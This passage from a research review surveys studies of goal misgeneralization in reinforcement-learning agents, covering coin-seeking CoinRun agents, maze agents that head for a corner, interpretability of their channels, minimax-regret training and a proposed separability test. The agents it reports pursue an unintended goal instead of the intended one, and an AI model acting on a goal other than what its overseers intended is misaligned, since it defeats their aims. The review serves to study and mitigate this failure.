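*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a related result about behaviour. It calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. Such levels give the agent no reason to stop pursuing the unintended goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and 1 per cent of training levels distinguish the goals. An agent that pursues the unintended goal optimally loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the rest. Its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce it. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether it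 happens depends on which policies the network and training method tend to produce.

A little variation in an object's position during training sometimes has a large effect. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the cheese's region in the top-right corner from 1 to 16, the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

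*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests agents in two mazes. In one, the unintended goal was a corner, and ordinary training on random levels produced agents that pursued it unless at least about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In the other, the unintended goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, and ordinary training worked once 1 per cent of levels had the cheese away from the dish. Agents may find it easier to tell two objects apart than to separate an object from its usual place, but the mazes also differ in other ways.

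These agents received a stack of 15-by-15 grids of yes-or-no values, so they did not have to extract objects from pixels. The grid containing a "yes" can represent what is present, and the position of the "yes" within that grid represents where it is. Goal misgeneralization still occurred, so separating "what" from "where" in the input does not ensure that an agent pursues the right goal.

### Evidence from trained agents

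Two analyses of agents that misgeneralize come close to testing the inference. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) grouped the activations of a CoinRun agent into features that detect objects and measured how each feature affected the value function. One feature appeared to detect coins. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) repeated the analysis on levels with randomly placed coins. Several features now seemed to respond to coins, some together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. They suggested that the agent's detection of coins depended on context, but called the results somewhat inconclusive.

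Jacob Hilton, whose tools they had used, commented on the post. Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but saw several problems with the analysis of its features:

- The agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the new levels came from the slightly different Procgen version. The test images were therefore less familiar than the researchers may have realized.
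- The researchers had used the new levels both to choose the most important features and to measure their effect on the value. The original coin feature might still have had an effect, but one too weak for it to be chosen.
- The example images for a feature are the ones that activate it most. A feature that gives coins only a small weight can still have coins in most of its examples.
- If the coin feature did matter less in the new levels, either the early layers were activating it less or the later layers were giving it less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both and suggested checking.

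The last point matters most for separability. If the early layers respond less to a coin in the middle of the level, the feature itself depends on location. It could still be separable, like the unit that responds only to cheese in the corner. If the feature responds equally everywhere but the later layers don't use it, the response table would be perfectly separable and would wrongly suggest that the agent pursues coins wherever they are.

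*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a blog post from July 2023, describes the later layers of the maze agent. In the last convolutional layer, many channels seem to represent a direction of travel. The mouse goes up when the activations of channel 121 have a high sum, and right when those of channel 73 do. The table covers mazes in which the mouse was at a junction between the cheese and the corner and the activations of channel 73 summed to more than 30.

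| Outcome | Cheese inside the training region | Cheese outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes right, towards the cheese | 98% | 33% |
| Mouse goes right, towards the corner | 0% | 65% |
| Mouse goes another way | 2% | 2% |

Inside the training region, a high value looks like a reliable sign that the cheese is to the right. Outside it, a high value points to the corner twice as often as to the cheese, and the mouse almost always follows it. A researcher who labelled the channel using only training levels would have misread the mouse's goal. This comparison probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the junctions inside the region were closer to the cheese on average.

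An intervention confirmed that these signals affect the mouse's behaviour. In 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found the cheese 40 per cent of the time. Setting channel 121 to zero raised this to 52 per cent, presumably because the channel had often sent the mouse up towards its old target.

The channels that Mini and colleagues identified halfway through the same network track the cheese even in places where it never appeared in training. This counts against a simple version of the inference, because the middle layers can represent cheese in much the same way everywhere even when the reward is fixed. Convolution makes this easy. The five-by-five training region also gave this agent some reason to locate the cheese rather than just head for the corner. The confusion between cheese and corner appears by the last convolutional layer, before the dense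 layer, so untrained dense weights cannot be the whole explanation. By that point, the network can combine information about the cheese, the walls and the edges of the image, and the channels represent moves rather than objects.

The more recent *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests behaviour in greater detail but does not measure features. It maps each agent's success in 122 levels that have the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. The map is like the cheese row of a response table, but shows the agent's score instead of a unit's activation. As the share of distinguishing levels rises, agents succeed at more of the positions, so learning to pursue cheese "anywhere" seems to be a matter of degree.

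The same work tests training methods that concentrate on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner maze, all of them prevented goal misgeneralization when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, when given the best possible score for each level, prevented it in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001 per cent. When it estimated the best score instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests.

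*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) tests whether a researcher can spot the problem in advance by reading the policy. Its agent learns a decision tree, which is a series of explicit yes-or-no tests, instead of a neural network. The agent trained in a small grid where the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava was moved. This supports the idea that a simple enough description can reveal a dependence on place before deployment. However, an agent that gets stuck has lost its skill, so this was not strictly goal misgeneralization. A small decision tree is also much easier to read than a convolutional network.

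The agents for a direct test already exist. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with the cheese placed within regions of different sizes, and Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of more than a dozen such agents. A researcher could place the cheese and the mouse, one at a time, at every square, average the responses over many wall layouts, and compute separability for each layer. If the inference is right, cheese preferences in the later layers should become more consistent across places as the training region grows. The mouse moved through the whole maze in every version, so responses to it would show how much consistency the design and ordinary training can produce.
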